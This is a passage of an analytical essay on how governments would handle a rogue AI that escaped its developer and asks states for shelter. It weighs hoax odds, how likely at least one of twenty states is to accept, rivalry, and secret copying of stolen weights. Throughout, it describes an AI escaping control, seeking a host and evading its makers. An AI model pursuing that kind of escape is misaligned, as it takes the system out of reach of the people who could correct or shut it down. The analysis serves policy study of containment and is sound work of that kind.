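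A stolen copy of an AI is more attractive to a state than a fugitive one, because a spy who takes the weights from a developer's computers brings the same capability without the record of escape. If the system did escape on its own, officials would want to know whether its instructions, weak security or something in its training had caused the escape, and they might not be able to find out.

### Holding it, and answering the origin state

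The useful test for the fishermen was what would happen if the receiving state locked them up, and the same test applies to an AI. If the state can confine the system, danger is a reason to do so, and the state can keep studying it. Otherwise, the state should refuse to run the system at all.

Sending the AI back would do little for public safety in either case because, unlike the fishermen, it might have other copies still running. To remove the danger, governments would have to find and delete every copy, which is why the players in RAND's exercises wanted China's help. A state that seriously feared a rogue AI would therefore hand over the file and also share what it knew about where the system had been.

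The origin state would almost certainly want the system returned or destroyed. How hard it pressed would depend on what it knew and what it could threaten. A small country that relied on the United States for defence or AI chips would have little reason to resist, and would probably report the system openly to gain favour. Turkey needed troops on the border to make Syria give way, but the United States could put considerable pressure on many countries just by restricting chip sales.

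China is in a different position, because Washington already restricts what it can buy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. A threat to impose controls that already exist is weak, but an offer to relax them in exchange for the system might work better, much as the promise of loans helped to free Fang.

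Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and an escaped Chinese system could also contact an American embassy. The United States would gain less from it if American models were better, but US intelligence agencies would still want to know how the Chinese developer worked and what data the model had processed.

### Who would answer the message

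Somebody junior would probably be the first to see a rogue AI's request for shelter, as in most of the human cases. The message would probably reach an embassy's public inbox, a police website or a cloud company's complaints desk, where the reader would take it for a joke or a fraud.

That reader would usually be right. Anyone can claim to be an escaped AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 messages with this claim is genuine, that 90 per cent of genuine ones include an impressive proof of ability, and that 1 per cent of hoaxes do too. Among 1,000 messages, about 0.9 genuine ones and 10 hoaxes would include proof, so a message with proof would have about an 8 per cent chance of being genuine.

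An 8 per cent chance that the offer is real justifies a second look, but not shelter. The outcome would then depend on whether whoever read the message passed it on, ideally to an intelligence service that knew which foreign models were missing. The best confirmation might come from the origin state. If it used the new US–China channel to warn that a model had escaped, the other side would also learn that the offer in its inbox was real.

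A person carrying the AI's weights on a drive would probably get a hearing sooner than the AI itself. Embassies have procedures for walk-ins, and they can check an employee badge from a well-known developer more easily than an anonymous message.

### Asking twenty states

After the Americans refused Mitrokhin, the second country he approached accepted him. An AI could send the same request to many governments at once. If *n* states each refuse independently with probability *r*, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − *r*ⁿ.

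| Chance that each state refuses | Chance that at least one of 20 accepts |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 96.6% | 50% |
| 99% | 18% |

If a rogue AI asked 20 states for shelter and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. To keep that chance below a fifth, each state would have to be about 99 per cent likely to refuse.

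In practice, governments would not decide independently. They would read the same news about what rogue AIs had done, face pressure from the same origin state, and follow each other's decisions, as Öcalan's later hosts did. If the average chance of refusal stays the same, this makes it less likely that any government accepts, because governments would tend to refuse together.

If 20 states each refuse a rogue AI with probability 0.9 and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is about 88 per cent. Now suppose there is an even chance that a recent disaster has alarmed them all, and that each state refuses with probability 0.99 if it has and 0.81 if it has not. The average probability of refusal is still 0.9, but the chance that at least one accepts falls to about 58 per cent, the average of 18 per cent with the disaster and 98.5 per cent without it. If all 20 states followed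 one state's decision, the chance would be 10 per cent.

Rivalry, however, can make states more willing to accept a rogue AI, as well as more alike in their decisions. A government that expects another to accept gains little safety by refusing, and may fall behind. If this reasoning lowered each state's chance of refusing from 90 to 80 per cent, the chance that at least one accepts would rise from 88 to 99 per cent.

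The 20 states would also differ widely. If 19 of them are each 99 per cent certain to refuse, the chance that at least one of those 19 accepts is only 17 per cent. Adding one state that is as likely to accept as to refuse raises the chance to 59 per cent. So whether any single government has the computing power, motive and confidence to accept matters more than how firmly most would refuse.

A rogue AI that asked many states for shelter would be more likely to find a host, but also more likely to be discovered, because each government it contacted might warn the origin state. If each of 20 governments had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one would. Gouzenko ran this sort of risk when he went from office to office in Ottawa.

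### The case that states would refuse

Governments say they do not want AI outside human control. On 19 November 2026 Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks American researchers were warning about. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren recount in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they travelled to China shortly before Trump's visit in May to argue that losing control of AI was a danger both countries shared.

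China would have self-interested reasons to refuse a rogue AI, which are more credible than a promise of goodwill. An AI that damaged Chinese networks would hurt China whoever had built it. Officials would also have to explain to their leaders why they had let in a system its makers could not control. Officials already tend to fear accepting a bad volunteer more than refusing a good one, and with AI the harm from accepting a bad one could be enormous.

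Governments' stated principles have been a poor guide to how they treat individual cases. The United States said it welcomed defectors but sent Kudirka back, and a government that says it opposes rogue AI could still keep one.

### The case that rivalry would make one accept

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the two countries as cooperating on AI's risks while competing for supremacy. Trump agreed to the alert channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China has as much reason to want to close the gap. A rival's best model would be more valuable to a state than almost anything a human defector could bring, and the state could take it without admitting that it had.

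The state could also use the system without trusting it. Much of the case for refusal assumes that the host gives the AI computing power and some freedom to act. A laboratory that kept a copy switched off, or ran it for a few hours at a time, would take a much smaller risk and could still learn a good deal about how the developer built it.

The disagreement is about whether officials believe they can contain the system. If they do, copying it seems to take little effort, and refusing it seems to give an advantage to whichever rival is less scrupulous. If they don't, cooperating with the origin state seems like the only safe course. Success at containing weaker systems could make them overconfident, while an escape like the one OpenAI reported should make them more careful.

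No major power seems likely to shelter a rogue AI openly. A state seems much more likely to hold a copy in secret, at least if it is behind in AI and has the computers to run the system. The system would not get the freedom it had asked for, but the origin state would still have lost its secret.

### Predictions and what would count against them

| If | Then probably | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
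| The message reaches a junior official or a company, with no proof | They treat it as a hoax, and no senior official hears of it | Such messages regularly reach intelligence services within a day or so |
| An intelligence service of a state that is behind obtains a rival's leading weights | It keeps a copy, whatever it tells the origin state | The state deletes the weights and lets the origin state verify this |
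| The system offers its services but keeps its weights elsewhere | The state stalls and tries to get the weights | The state gives it computing power on trust |
| The system has already caused deaths or serious damage in several countries | States refuse it openly and help to shut it down | A major power openly protects it |
| The receiving state depends on the origin state for chips or defence | It reports the system and gives it up | It keeps the system after the origin state has demanded it |
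| A person brings genuine weights | The state admits the person and decides separately about the model | The state turns the person away after confirming what they have |

The prediction about junior officials has the most support, because officials turned away Gouzenko, Kudirka and Medvid partly out of ignorance. The prediction about keeping a copy has the least, because people could not be copied. It would also be the hardest to test, since a state that kept a copy would have good reason to deny it, and the origin state might learn the truth only from a spy or a human defector.
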